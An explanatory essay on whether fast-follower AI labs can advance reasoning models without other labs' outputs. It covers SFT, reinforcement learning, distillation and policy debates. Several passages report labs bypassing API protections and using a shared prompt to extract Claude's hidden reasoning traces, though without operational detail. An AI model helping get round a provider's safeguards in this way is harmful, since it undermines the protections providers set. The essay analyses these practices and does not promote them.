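# Can fast-follower AI labs advance reasoning without frontier model outputs?

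## How reasoning models are trained, and how another lab's outputs get into them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released one, o1, in 2024. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released a rival, R1, in January 2025, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the lab trained it. DeepSeek and several other labs, most of them Chinese, are now fast followers, which means they release models that roughly match those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a few months after the originals. This delay is called the lab's lag.

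People disagree about how the followers advance their models' reasoning. One explanation is that they develop it themselves through reinforcement learning. The other is that they train on text from frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting text in bulk from its Claude models. It had raised the number to seven by September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Both explanations could be partly true, and knowing how a lab makes a reasoning model helps in judging how much each method contributes.

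### One problem, three stages

Take a contest problem that Guo and colleagues print among their training examples. The numbers a₁, …, aₙ are positive and add up to 17, and Sₙ is the smallest value that this sum can take:

√(1² + a₁²) + √(3² + a₂²) + … + √((2n − 1)² + aₙ²)

For exactly one n, Sₙ is a whole number. Find that n.

Each square root is the long side of a right-angled triangle with legs 2k − 1 and aₖ. When the triangles are placed corner to corner, their long sides form a path that runs 17 across and 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = n² up. The shortest such path is a straight line, so Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289). Writing this whole number as m gives (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289. The only factor pair that works is 1 and 289, so m = 145 and n = 12.

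In pre-training, a model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. DeepSeek's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which DeepSeek describes as plain web pages and e-books. The model isn't given problems to solve at this stage, but the text includes plenty of mathematics with worked solutions. From these the model learns that sums of square roots tend to go with triangles, and that minimising under a constraint tends to go with certain tools of calculus. When asked for n, a base model continues the text in some plausible way, which is occasionally a correct solution but more often a wrong one. Guo and colleagues think this makes the later stages possible, because the base model can already produce candidate solutions and reinforcement learning can pick out the good ones.

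Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model complete examples of what it should write. Here the example is the question followed by a response several pages long. The response opens with a reasoning trace, the written intermediate steps. The trace notices the triangles, drops them, sets up the minimisation by calculus instead and arrives at √(n⁴ + 289). Then comes a doubt ("Wait, that seems too simplified"), a recheck of every step, and only after that the factoring of 289. A tidy solution for the reader follows. Training adjusts the model so as to make each successive token of this response more probable. In symbols, it minimises

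−Σⱼ log p(uⱼ | question, u₁, …, uⱼ₋₁)

where u₁, u₂, … are the tokens of the example. Nothing in the formula depends on whether 12 is right, and a model would learn a trace that ended in 13 just as readily. Nothing in it depends on who wrote the tokens either. In this case the writer was an earlier checkpoint of DeepSeek's own model: the lab sampled several responses to each question and kept only the correct ones. It made about 600,000 of R1's roughly 800,000 SFT examples that way, and the mathematical ones run to some 6,100 tokens on average. Had the traces come from o1 instead, the training procedure would have been the same.

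Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards discards the example response and keeps only the question and its answer, 12. The model writes its own attempts, 16 per question in DeepSeek's runs, and a simple program compares each final answer with 12. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, with a further reward for correct formatting. Suppose four of the sixteen attempts end in 12. DeepSeek's update method, called GRPO, makes text like those four more probable and text like the other twelve less probable. Over thousands of steps, the model increasingly works in ways that produce correct answers. If none of the sixteen attempts reaches 12, the model learns nothing from the question about finding the answer, which is why a base model's occasional successes matter so much.

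This stage needs a great deal of computing and questions with checkable answers. DeepSeek used 26,000 math questions and left out proofs, because a program cannot easily tell whether a proof is correct. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that generating attempts takes most of the computing in reinforcement learning, and that another model's text cannot replace them. A follower therefore still has to generate its own attempts, whatever it takes from a leader.

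In practice, training pipelines repeat fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. R1's pipeline started with a base model and a few thousand cold-start examples (worked examples that a model sees before any reinforcement learning), followed by reinforcement learning, then the 800,000 SFT examples, and then more reinforcement learning. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), recipes had by 2026 split further into separate training for many specialist models, which some labs then merge into one.

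### The two meanings of distillation

Much of the public argument turns on the word "distillation", and the word has changed its meaning. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it for a way of training a small network, the student, on the full set of probabilities that a large one, the teacher, gives to every possible answer. Show the large network a picture of a BMW and it will give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far tinier one. Those ratios carry information about how the network generalises, and the bare label "BMW" does not. To bring the small probabilities out, they divided the network's raw scores zᵢ by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

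qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The student then learns to match the teacher's probabilities. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller one was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74.

A language model produces such a set of probabilities at every position, with one for each token in its vocabulary. A lab that owns the teacher can read all of them, but one that pays for access through an API, the interface by which outside programs query a model, mostly gets text. Lambert says the technical form of distillation is therefore not possible from API models. Such a lab can still distill in the everyday sense, by training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic uses the word in this sense, and adds that labs routinely distill their own models to get smaller and cheaper versions.

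The two meanings of distillation are closely related. In the everyday sense, distillation is SFT on another model's text. Lambert shows in *Lecture 7* that the distillation loss reduces to the SFT formula above, with the teacher's tokens as u₁, u₂ and so on, if one replaces the teacher's distribution over whole responses with a single response to which the teacher assigns high probability.

Copying a teacher's text has a known weakness, which Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes. The student practises only in situations that the teacher gets into, so if it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it drifts further and further from anything it saw in training. One remedy is to have the student generate the text and the teacher score every token. This requires the teacher's probabilities, and normally a teacher that splits text into the same tokens as the student.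 Lambert gives the need for matching tokens as part of the reason the method does well within a single lab's family of models. A follower can use this method with an in-house teacher, meaning its own model producing training data for its others, but not with Claude through an API.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, extends the term "distillation" further to include using a frontier model as a judge or verifier during reinforcement learning. Labs outside China distill too. Sokhansanj cites Elon Musk's court testimony that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally do this to one another.

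### The routes

Frontier outputs, meaning any text that a frontier model produces and another lab uses in training, can enter at every stage.

Reasoning traces are the richest kind of output. A trace for the problem above includes the false start, the change of method and the recheck, and a follower can use it directly as an SFT example. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says distillation is mainly used to seed reasoning behaviour in a model with them, before a long stretch of the lab's own work. Leading labs have responded by hiding their traces. Google's Gemini used to show them to users but stopped, and Lambert thinks this was probably because Google feared distillation.

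Sources disagree about whether followers obtain the hidden traces. Lambert says they do, by bypassing the API's intended behaviour, and he connects this with some Chinese models introducing themselves as Claude. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces. Sokhansanj, writing in July 2026, saw no evidence that anyone was obtaining full nonpublic reasoning chains. Anthropic's report does not settle the matter because it describes only an attempt, and a model that calls itself Claude could have learned to do so from ordinary answers.

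Final answers are easier to get than the reasoning behind them, but they make worse training examples. A model trained to answer a question with "12" learns little about how to find 12, and Lambert expects data without the reasoning to be very hard to train on. In reinforcement learning, however, the final answer is what the checking program needs. A follower with hard questions but no answer key could ask a frontier model for the answers.

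A frontier model can also act as a grader, sorting good SFT examples from bad ones or scoring attempts at tasks that no simple program can check, usually against a rubric (a list of criteria written for that task). Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude in this way. Lambert doubts that this helps much during reinforcement learning, because the grades are messy and the strongest models cost too much. The size of R1-Zero's training run supports his point about cost. R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, trained on 512 attempts per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. It used automatic checks, but grading with a frontier model would have meant paying for that model to read every attempt. Filtering a fixed set of SFT examples is much cheaper. For R1, DeepSeek used its own model, DeepSeek-V3, for this kind of judging.

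Someone also has to write the tasks and, for coding or computer use, build the environment around them, such as a code repository with a bug and tests that pass once the bug is fixed. Lambert says finding the prompts is often the hardest part of building an SFT set today. To build tasks from programming contests, DeepSeek gathered 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. Neither site publishes its test cases, so DeepSeek had an older model of its own, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate tests. It then used correct submissions to find and discard invalid tests, and from the rest selected those that caught faulty submissions. A frontier model could do V2.5's job, probably better. This would be hard to detect afterwards, because the follower's model would practise on exercises the frontier model wrote without ever imitating its text.

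Another lab's outputs can also get into training data through web pages, with no effort from the lab doing the training. People post chatbot answers online and any large crawl collects them, so providers can't prevent this by banning accounts. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some pages in their base model's training text contain a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, though they say they did not include such text on purpose.

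A follower can also get frontier text indirectly, by training on the outputs of an open model whose developers trained it on a frontier model's outputs. Critics call this "distillation washing". Lambert offers a more innocent explanation. Researchers who build open reasoning datasets have found that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model, so labs may choose open models simply because they are easier to work with. DeepSeek released six smaller models distilled from R1, according to the abstract of the first version of *DeepSeek-R1*. If R1 learned anything from OpenAI's text, those six models probably inherited some of it.

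The last route needs no outputs, because a follower can learn from a leader's release or papers that something can be done. The same abstract compares R1 with a specific version of o1 by name. OpenAI hid o1's traces but not its scores, and a lab that knows such scores are attainable can aim for them with some confidence that the effort will be worthwhile. Papers reveal more, and any lab can learn from another's. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who called R1 "quite influential" among others in the field. Cutting off a follower's accounts does not close this route, since a leader would have to stop publishing papers and releasing models to do that.

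### Three questions to keep apart

Can a follower reach a known level of capability without frontier outputs, how long would that take, and could it go beyond the leader? These are separate questions, and evidence on one is easily presented as an answer to another.

DeepSeek claimed that R1 performed comparably to o1, a level OpenAI had already reached. R1 counts as reaching that level independently only if its training relied little on text from OpenAI's models. Anthropic complains that distillation lets competitors acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent development, which seems to assume that independent development would eventually produce the same capabilities.

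Lambert cites an example from Anthropic to show that a student model can overtake its teacher. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one time ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes much of this to good internal distillation from Opus. But Anthropic had full access to Opus, so the example is weaker evidence of what a follower can do from outside. A follower that caught up with the leader would also face the leader's problem of having no stronger model to learn from.

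Anyone who proposes that a leading lab slow down needs answers to all three questions. If followers stall without new frontier outputs, the leader can pause and keep most of its lead. If they are only slowed, they can catch up during the pause. If they can move past the leader's level on their own, they will overtake it if the pause is long enough.

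## The view that followers need frontier outputs to keep pace

A leading lab pays a great deal to find out how to make a model solve hard problems. Once it sells access to the model, anyone who can get an account can collect the solutions. People who think followers depend on frontier outputs build their case on that difference in cost, and largely in their own words it goes like this:

1. Progress at the frontier comes increasingly from reinforcement learning, which is an expensive search. The Economist, in an October 2026 article that the Hindustan Times also carries, calls it a "less efficient technique" than learning from text. American firms now spend more than half of their computing on it and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024.
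2. A leader's outputs hand over what the search found. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, argues that followers need not "iteratively climb the ladder themselves" and can make "larger gains per step".
3. Followers have far less computing power, or compute. "It is compute constraints that limit their ability to keep up," according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper.
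4. Their pace therefore depends on the leader's. "If America speeds up, so might China," as The Economist puts it, and if America slowed down, Chinese labs would too.

The view that followers need frontier outputs to keep pace is a claim about speed. Some people conclude from it that a follower can never overtake the leader, but they usually give too little support for that conclusion.

### What a follower saves

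Suppose a base model solves problems as hard as the earlier contest problem about sums of square roots once in a thousand attempts. If the lab samples sixteen attempts per question, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. Most questions then produce no correct attempt for reinforcement learning to reinforce, though the lab still pays for every attempt. Now suppose the lab first fine-tunes the model on a leader's worked solutions to similar problems, raising its success rate to one in four. The chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or about 99%.

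These numbers are made up, but CNAS describes the same mechanism. Fine-tuning lets the model solve more problems during reinforcement learning, so it has more successes to learn from. The improved model can then supply better data for the next round of training. The leader's hardware also generates the text, which leaves the follower's chips free for other uses.

However, the worked solutions in the example don't have to come from a leading lab. Anything that raised the success rate to one in four would work, including easier practice problems or traces from an in-house teacher model. The argument that followers depend on frontier outputs holds only if these substitutes are much worse or much more expensive, which they might be for a lab short of compute.

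Few dispute that the followers are short of compute, but the size of the gap depends on which firms are counted. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined. That comparison leaves out the much larger Alibaba and ByteDance, which now train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. Anthropic also cites an estimate that America would have roughly 11 times the compute of China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls, and a forecast that Huawei's chips will supply 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

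### From "faster" to "never first"

The leading labs mostly make the modest version of the claim. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the Chinese labs' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Its September *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) again describes the benefit as saving time, computing power and cost. In a memo quoted by the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs".

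Anthropic also estimates that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it cut off China's access to both smuggled or offshore chips and American model outputs. China would still match the American models of 2028, but in 2029 or 2030. The forecast gives no separate figure for outputs, so one can't tell how much of the delay would come from losing them and how much from losing the chips. Anthropic's announcement of the paper also warns that China could overtake the United States if policymakers leave the loopholes open.

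Others make stronger claims about distillation. The forecaster Peter Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that it lets China develop better AI than it otherwise could, which is a claim about quality as well as speed. In a September advisory reported by CyberScoop, three American security agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed in the same report, published by The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, and called distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

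The Economist cites unnamed experts who compare follower labs to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison works only if the followers' own contribution is small, which is disputed. Chinese labs train their own base models and run their own reinforcement learning, and The Economist itself says that much of China's progress is homegrown. It also says that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the NeurIPS conference. If the comparison does hold, cutting off access to frontier outputs is an odd policy for anyone whose main aim is to stay ahead, because followers that rely on those outputs would remain behind. The Economist suggests that American labs may come to regret doing so.

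*AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter about AI in China, gives a different reason: copying closes a gap quickly but can keep followers behind because they never learn to go first. It draws a parallel with a story in Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, in which a Soviet official hands engineers a smuggled Texan microchip and tells them to copy it exactly. Miller thinks this approach kept the Soviet chip industry permanently in second place. Some Chinese executives have similar worries. DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between originality and imitation. ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming, who has banned his own lab from distilling other companies' models, reportedly told staff that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it "difficult to truly surpass".

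According to the newsletter, Chinese labs' innovations mostly serve products that imitate American ones. One of its sources said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022.

The imitation argument is about followers' dependence on a leader's example, which they can follow without using its models' outputs. A lab that relies on leaders for direction would slow down if they stopped releasing products, even if it kept all its accounts with them. The argument is therefore better evidence about what followers would do in a pause than about whether they need the outputs. It also describes a habit, which followers could change once they had nobody left to imitate.

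### Inventing, replicating and distilling

Epoch AI asks how a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up. The lab could invent better methods, replicate the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps that lab more than the leaders, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both benefit equally.

Of the three, only invention gives a poorer lab a direct chance of overtaking a richer one, and Epoch doubts that it favours poorer labs. DeepSeek invented GRPO and multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. But most of an AI lab's compute goes on experiments, so richer labs can test more ideas. Some inventions, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, also save more compute the more a lab uses. Richer labs also pay more. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about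 twice as much as one at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

Teams have replicated frontier systems more successfully than the dependence argument implies. A small academic team knew only the outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, but built something close to it within seven months. Their system scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. After OpenAI announced o1, several labs produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Whether R1 counts as replication or distillation is part of the dispute.

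Epoch still doubts that replication makes up for a tenfold gap. A lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leaders kept improving their models. The leaders can also learn from the followers' papers. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they still have to do extensive research even when they copy ideas.

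That leaves distillation, which Epoch finds the most convincing way for a poorer lab to keep up. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, the pre-training compute savings were several-fold on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and several orders of magnitude on the MATH benchmark. Because these results differ so much, Epoch is wary of relying on any one test, and it finds the broader evidence patchy. Olmo 3, an open American model, outperformed the best open models of its size with six times fewer training tokens, but other methods also contributed, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though GPT-5-mini does noticeably worse on some benchmarks.

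Epoch's "weak" guess is that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. This supports the view that outputs help followers a great deal. It gives less support to the idea that outputs determine followers' pace, because Epoch considers compute the biggest factor and thinks a poorer lab would still have to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Leaders can also withhold their best models. Epoch doesn't rule out that poorer labs could compete at the frontier, especially after an algorithmic breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

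### Who gains if people believe it

Leading labs have a financial stake in this view. *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* (The Economist, July 2026) includes one comparison in which use of American models had risen by two-thirds while use of Chinese models had tripled. Customers and officials who think of the cheap models as copies have a reason to avoid or restrict them. Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls and a law making distillation attacks illegal, both of which would hold back its competitors.

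The view also helps defend export controls. DeepSeek's success looked like evidence that the controls had failed, but Anthropic argues that people conclude this only because they can't see the distillation. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) likewise treats distillation as a way around the controls. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, observes that beliefs linking China's rise in AI to acquisition and theft shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

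The security agencies' advisory isn't fully independent support, because OpenAI and Anthropic strongly championed the investigation behind it, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). The labs are sometimes more careful than the government. The agencies said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that K3 had been distilled from another model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

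Their opponents have interests too. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter defending distillation as an ordinary technique, and Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it. Nvidia sells chips that the controls keep out of China, and Meta released an open model in August that it had trained partly by distillation. People who want a pause in AI development also have a reason to hope the dependence view is right, because a pause would then be much less risky for America.

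None of this makes the view false, and some of its supporters have acted on it at their own expense. The Economist reports that Anthropic's measures against distillation might cost it 5–7% of its revenue. CNAS reasons similarly about the followers, saying that distilling on this scale would be a "remarkable strategic error" if it didn't help them. But a lab would also pay to distill if doing so only saved time. A former ByteDance researcher quoted by AI Under Heaven said that some labs distilled from Claude "just to be fast".

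### What should happen if the view is right

If followers do need frontier outputs to keep pace, several things should be true, some of them easier to check than others.

- Followers should match a new capability some months after a leader starts selling it, and rarely get there first. AI Under Heaven puts the usual delay at four to six months. The trouble is that a steady compute gap would also produce a steady lag, and Epoch AI leans towards that explanation.
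- When leaders cut off access, the lag should grow, though not at once, because a lab can go on using text it has already collected. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, estimates that it could almost double. No change after a long and effective cut-off would count heavily against the view.
- Given the same base model and the same compute, training with frontier outputs should beat training without them by a wide margin, and text from an in-house teacher should not make up the difference. CNAS says a full-scale test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and need data that outside analysts can't get, so the evidence has to come from smaller models.
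- Reinforcement learning on a base model that has seen no frontier text should stall early, or cost far more.
- Followers should take longest to match models that leaders keep from the public. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill its restricted models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. It also finds, however, that distilled reasoning carries over to subjects the collected text hardly mentions, so followers might get part of the way from the models on sale.
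- Followers should do better on skills that are easy to extract. Chinese models do come closer to American ones in coding and science than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, but CNAS concedes that labs which simply put useful skills first would show the same pattern.
- On the water-skier version, no follower should lead on an important capability, and in a pause the followers should draw level and then stop. One clear counterexample would refute this version, but Anthropic's claim about time and cost would survive it.

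## The view that frontier outputs save followers time but are not needed

People who hold this view accept that frontier outputs help followers, but they don't think followers depend on them. In their view, worked solutions from a stronger model let a lab start quickly, but the lab could start in other ways, and most of what makes its models good comes from work it does afterwards.

Kevin Xu, an investor who visited most of China's leading labs in 2026, writes in his newsletter, Interconnected, that losing access to American models would be "a temporary setback for some labs", after which "life moves on". Nathan Lambert, who has toured many of the same labs, wrote on Interconnects in February that he wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in their post-training (all the training that follows pre-training). Sokhansanj, more cautiously, says nobody knows how much distillation contributes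 and that governments should find out before they restrict it.

### How a follower could manage alone

A follower can learn how to train a reasoning model from methods that other labs have published. DeepSeek's paper describes a model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason without worked examples. Ideas about model design also spread through publication. Academics did much of the work on Gated Delta Networks, a memory-saving design introduced in late 2024, and by mid-2026 frontier-scale models used related designs, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (2026). One of these models is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Moonshot says changes to design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning compute into capability. A lab wouldn't learn how to make such changes by imitating Claude's answers, although Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help with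 research on model design.

Followers can also check answers without a teacher. A lab with no worked solutions can sample many attempts from its own model, keep the correct ones, fine-tune on them and repeat. Suppose again that a base model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts. Collecting 5,000 correct solutions would take about 5 million attempts, roughly as many as R1-Zero made in its entire training run. If fine-tuning on those solutions raised the success rate to one in a hundred, the next 5,000 would take only 500,000 attempts. The success rates are invented, but they show why losing a teacher might require much more compute at first and matter less later. A lab with enough compute for large-scale reinforcement learning probably has enough for this too.

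The method fails if the model never succeeds, or if no program can recognise success. People who hold this view reply that getting a first success is rarely what limits reinforcement learning. In the podcast *Open models recap* (2026), Lambert and Brand say the harder job is finding problems that current models can't yet solve, with environments where the model can't earn the reward by cheating. They assume that Chinese and American labs are both working on this.

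Data is the third thing a follower could get elsewhere. American labs also train their models on examples from a more capable source, human experts. Firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor pay programmers and consultants to produce and evaluate examples, and sell the results to OpenAI and Anthropic for millions of dollars. Copying a model is cheaper and easier than hiring experts, but China has plenty of experts whom its labs could hire instead.

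China doesn't yet have much of an industry for hiring them. One Chinese team told Xu's group that it had tried local data vendors and found the quality poor. Xu calls this a problem, but "not a hard problem", because the business has low barriers to entry and someone will meet the demand. He contrasts it with building the most advanced chip-making machines. When Lambert visited Chinese labs in April, he also found that they used little outside data. By July he was hearing about new Chinese data companies, although his co-host, Florian Brand, was wary of relying on the labs' own accounts.

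Some Chinese labs buy specialised American datasets after American labs have had exclusive use of them. A Beijing researcher told Grace Shao, in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs* (2026), that American labs pay tens of millions of dollars for this exclusivity, and that Chinese labs wait two or three months for it to end, then pay a tenth or a twentieth of the price. This practice could produce a lag of several months without any distillation. It also leaves the Chinese labs dependent on American suppliers, which the US government could bar from selling to them. Some data may be too expensive for them even at the later price. In the same interview, Lambert said he didn't see Chinese labs paying for examples from lawyers, doctors and financial experts, who charge hundreds of dollars an hour.

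Finally, a lab can use its own models as teachers. Zhipu's recipe for GLM-5, as Lambert summarises it, uses distillation to pass skills from one stage of training to the next. Outside teachers may also be easier to replace than they look, because researchers don't know how to get the most out of the strongest ones. Lambert says the best open set of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small model, and that many people have tried and failed to make a better one with stronger teachers. He isn't sure that an Olmo model, from the family he used to help build, would get smarter if he fine-tuned it on Claude's reasoning traces. However, he suspects the cause may be the base models' earlier training, which a lab that controls its own pre-training could change.

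### How much Lambert thinks the outputs add

In Interconnects' *The distillation panic* (2026), Lambert complains that people use one word for two kinds of conduct. Some labs bypass an API's protections to extract hidden reasoning, or lie about who they are. Many more, including university groups and American start-ups, use a stronger model's ordinary answers somewhere in their training. He would call only the first "jailbreaking" or "abuse".

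Ordinary use can be hard to define. A lab might use GPT to produce examples to train a small model that turns PDFs into clean text, run the small model over a huge collection of documents, and train a new language model on the resulting text. Lambert asks whether the new model is distilled from GPT. It has learned from text that GPT helped prepare, but the knowledge in that text came from the documents.

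His estimate of the effect varies widely by lab. In February he called the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek negligible. Anthropic attributed about 16.4 million to Moonshot and MiniMax combined. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that these totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. By comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens.

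Lambert nevertheless thinks that distillation matters less than it used to. A few years ago a lab could get close to the frontier by fine-tuning alone, so a million good transcripts from Claude would have helped a lot. Now fine-tuning is followed by a long stretch of reinforcement learning, which contributes more of the final performance. Distillation still helps a lab enter an unfamiliar field. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A follower could collect a frontier model's answers to similar problems, fine-tune on them and continue training from there. He thinks this might gain it a few months in that field.

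Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued instead in July that Chinese labs were using the strongest American models to grade attempts during reinforcement learning, which would make distillation more important as that stage grew. Lambert answered with his point about the cost of grading the tens of millions of attempts in a big run. The February figures fit his reply, since the three accused labs together had made only about 16 million exchanges.

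The September figures fit it less well. That month, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), so the number of requests no longer rules out grading on that scale. But Anthropic also said that the accounts used the same prompt to extract Claude's reasoning. This suggests that Alibaba wanted traces for fine-tuning, which is where Lambert thinks distillation helps most.

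Lambert's main example is Kimi K3. When it came out, only models from Anthropic and OpenAI ranked above it on the Artificial Analysis index, and he concluded that illicit distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". But a high ranking isn't evidence of where a model's training text came from, and Anthropic had already caught Moonshot collecting text from Claude. Lambert's argument about timing is better. He thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late for K3 to have learned much from it, which counts against the agencies' claim about that model. K3 could still have learned from earlier versions of Claude.

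He and Brand also point out that if distillation explained the Chinese models, anyone could catch up with K3 or GLM by distilling from them. Some American developers have tried something close to this. Thompson, quoted by Gruber (2026), says American makers of open models "end up distilling the distillation" because they obey the leaders' terms of service and learn from Chinese models instead. Lambert says Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese ones, yet in July he still didn't count them among the close competitors of Kimi and GLM. Text from a stronger model evidently wasn't enough for Nvidia to catch up, though traces taken directly from the leading models might have helped more than second-hand ones.

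### Where they disagree

Xu thinks labs distill because they are short of data. Lambert puts more weight on their shortage of chips, which a leader's API helps make up for. If Xu is right, losing access to frontier outputs would do less harm as China's data industry grew, whereas on Lambert's account the harm would last as long as chips were scarce, because labs would have to divert chips from reinforcement learning to generate examples.

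Xu's explanation also implies that some labs would suffer more than others. He argues that independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have little data of their own, whereas labs inside Alibaba, Xiaomi or ByteDance can use data on the activity of their parent companies' customers. He saw support for this in Anthropic's February report, which named only independent companies. But in September, Anthropic called Alibaba's distillation campaign the largest it had seen, and a wire story carried by 93.5 The Lloyd lists Xiaomi among the seven labs Anthropic named. Xu had said that big companies might be distilling without having been caught, but he expected them to need it much less. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are hard to reconcile with that expectation.

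Later evidence also weakens Sokhansanj's example. Writing in July, he noted that DeepSeek had made far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet had one of China's most powerful models. He suggested that its use of Claude might therefore have been no more than what "every AI company does". Anthropic has since attributed more than 12 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Those exchanges came too late to explain the strength of DeepSeek V4, which was available in preview by May, but they show that DeepSeek was willing to collect on a large scale. They also make the February count of 150,000 a less reliable guide to how much it had taken before. That count covered only Claude, and only the accounts that Anthropic had detected.

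His broader point still holds, because the September disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Sokhansanj wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to study whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities and whether open models already offer the same benefit. If open models do, blocking access to Claude would achieve little. Lambert is also unsure about magnitudes. He told Shao that the biggest unknown was how much the labs hack APIs for reasoning traces and how much they use the APIs as paying customers. But he has also called stopping the hacking important for keeping America's lead, which suggests he thinks the traces have more than negligible value.

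Xu and Lambert also disagree about whether cutting off distillation is good policy for a country that wants to stay ahead. Xu has suggested to Lambert, in a version of the imitation argument, that allowing some distillation might keep Chinese labs behind. Lambert reports the idea with some sympathy but still wants the leading labs to protect their hidden traces. Xu's suggestion assumes that distillation has replaced the labs' own research, but K3's new design is evidence that it hasn't at Moonshot.

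### What should happen if this view is right

This view predicts that if followers were effectively cut off from frontier outputs, their lag would grow for a while and then shrink as they found other sources of data. A longer lag that lasted for years, with no change in the supply of chips, would count against the view. If Xu is right about who needs the outputs, independent labs should lose more ground than labs inside large companies. The view can also be tested without a cut-off. ByteDance's founder has banned the company from distilling other companies' models, so if the view is right, ByteDance should stay close to rivals that still distill.

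These tests need a good measure of lag, and current estimates differ by about as much as the effect being tested. In July, Lambert thought K3 had reduced the gap from 6–9 months to 3–5. In December, *China's AI runs on American chips* (Rodriguez, 2026) put it at 6.5 months across dozens of tests. The methods differ, so the two figures don't show that the gap grew between July and December.

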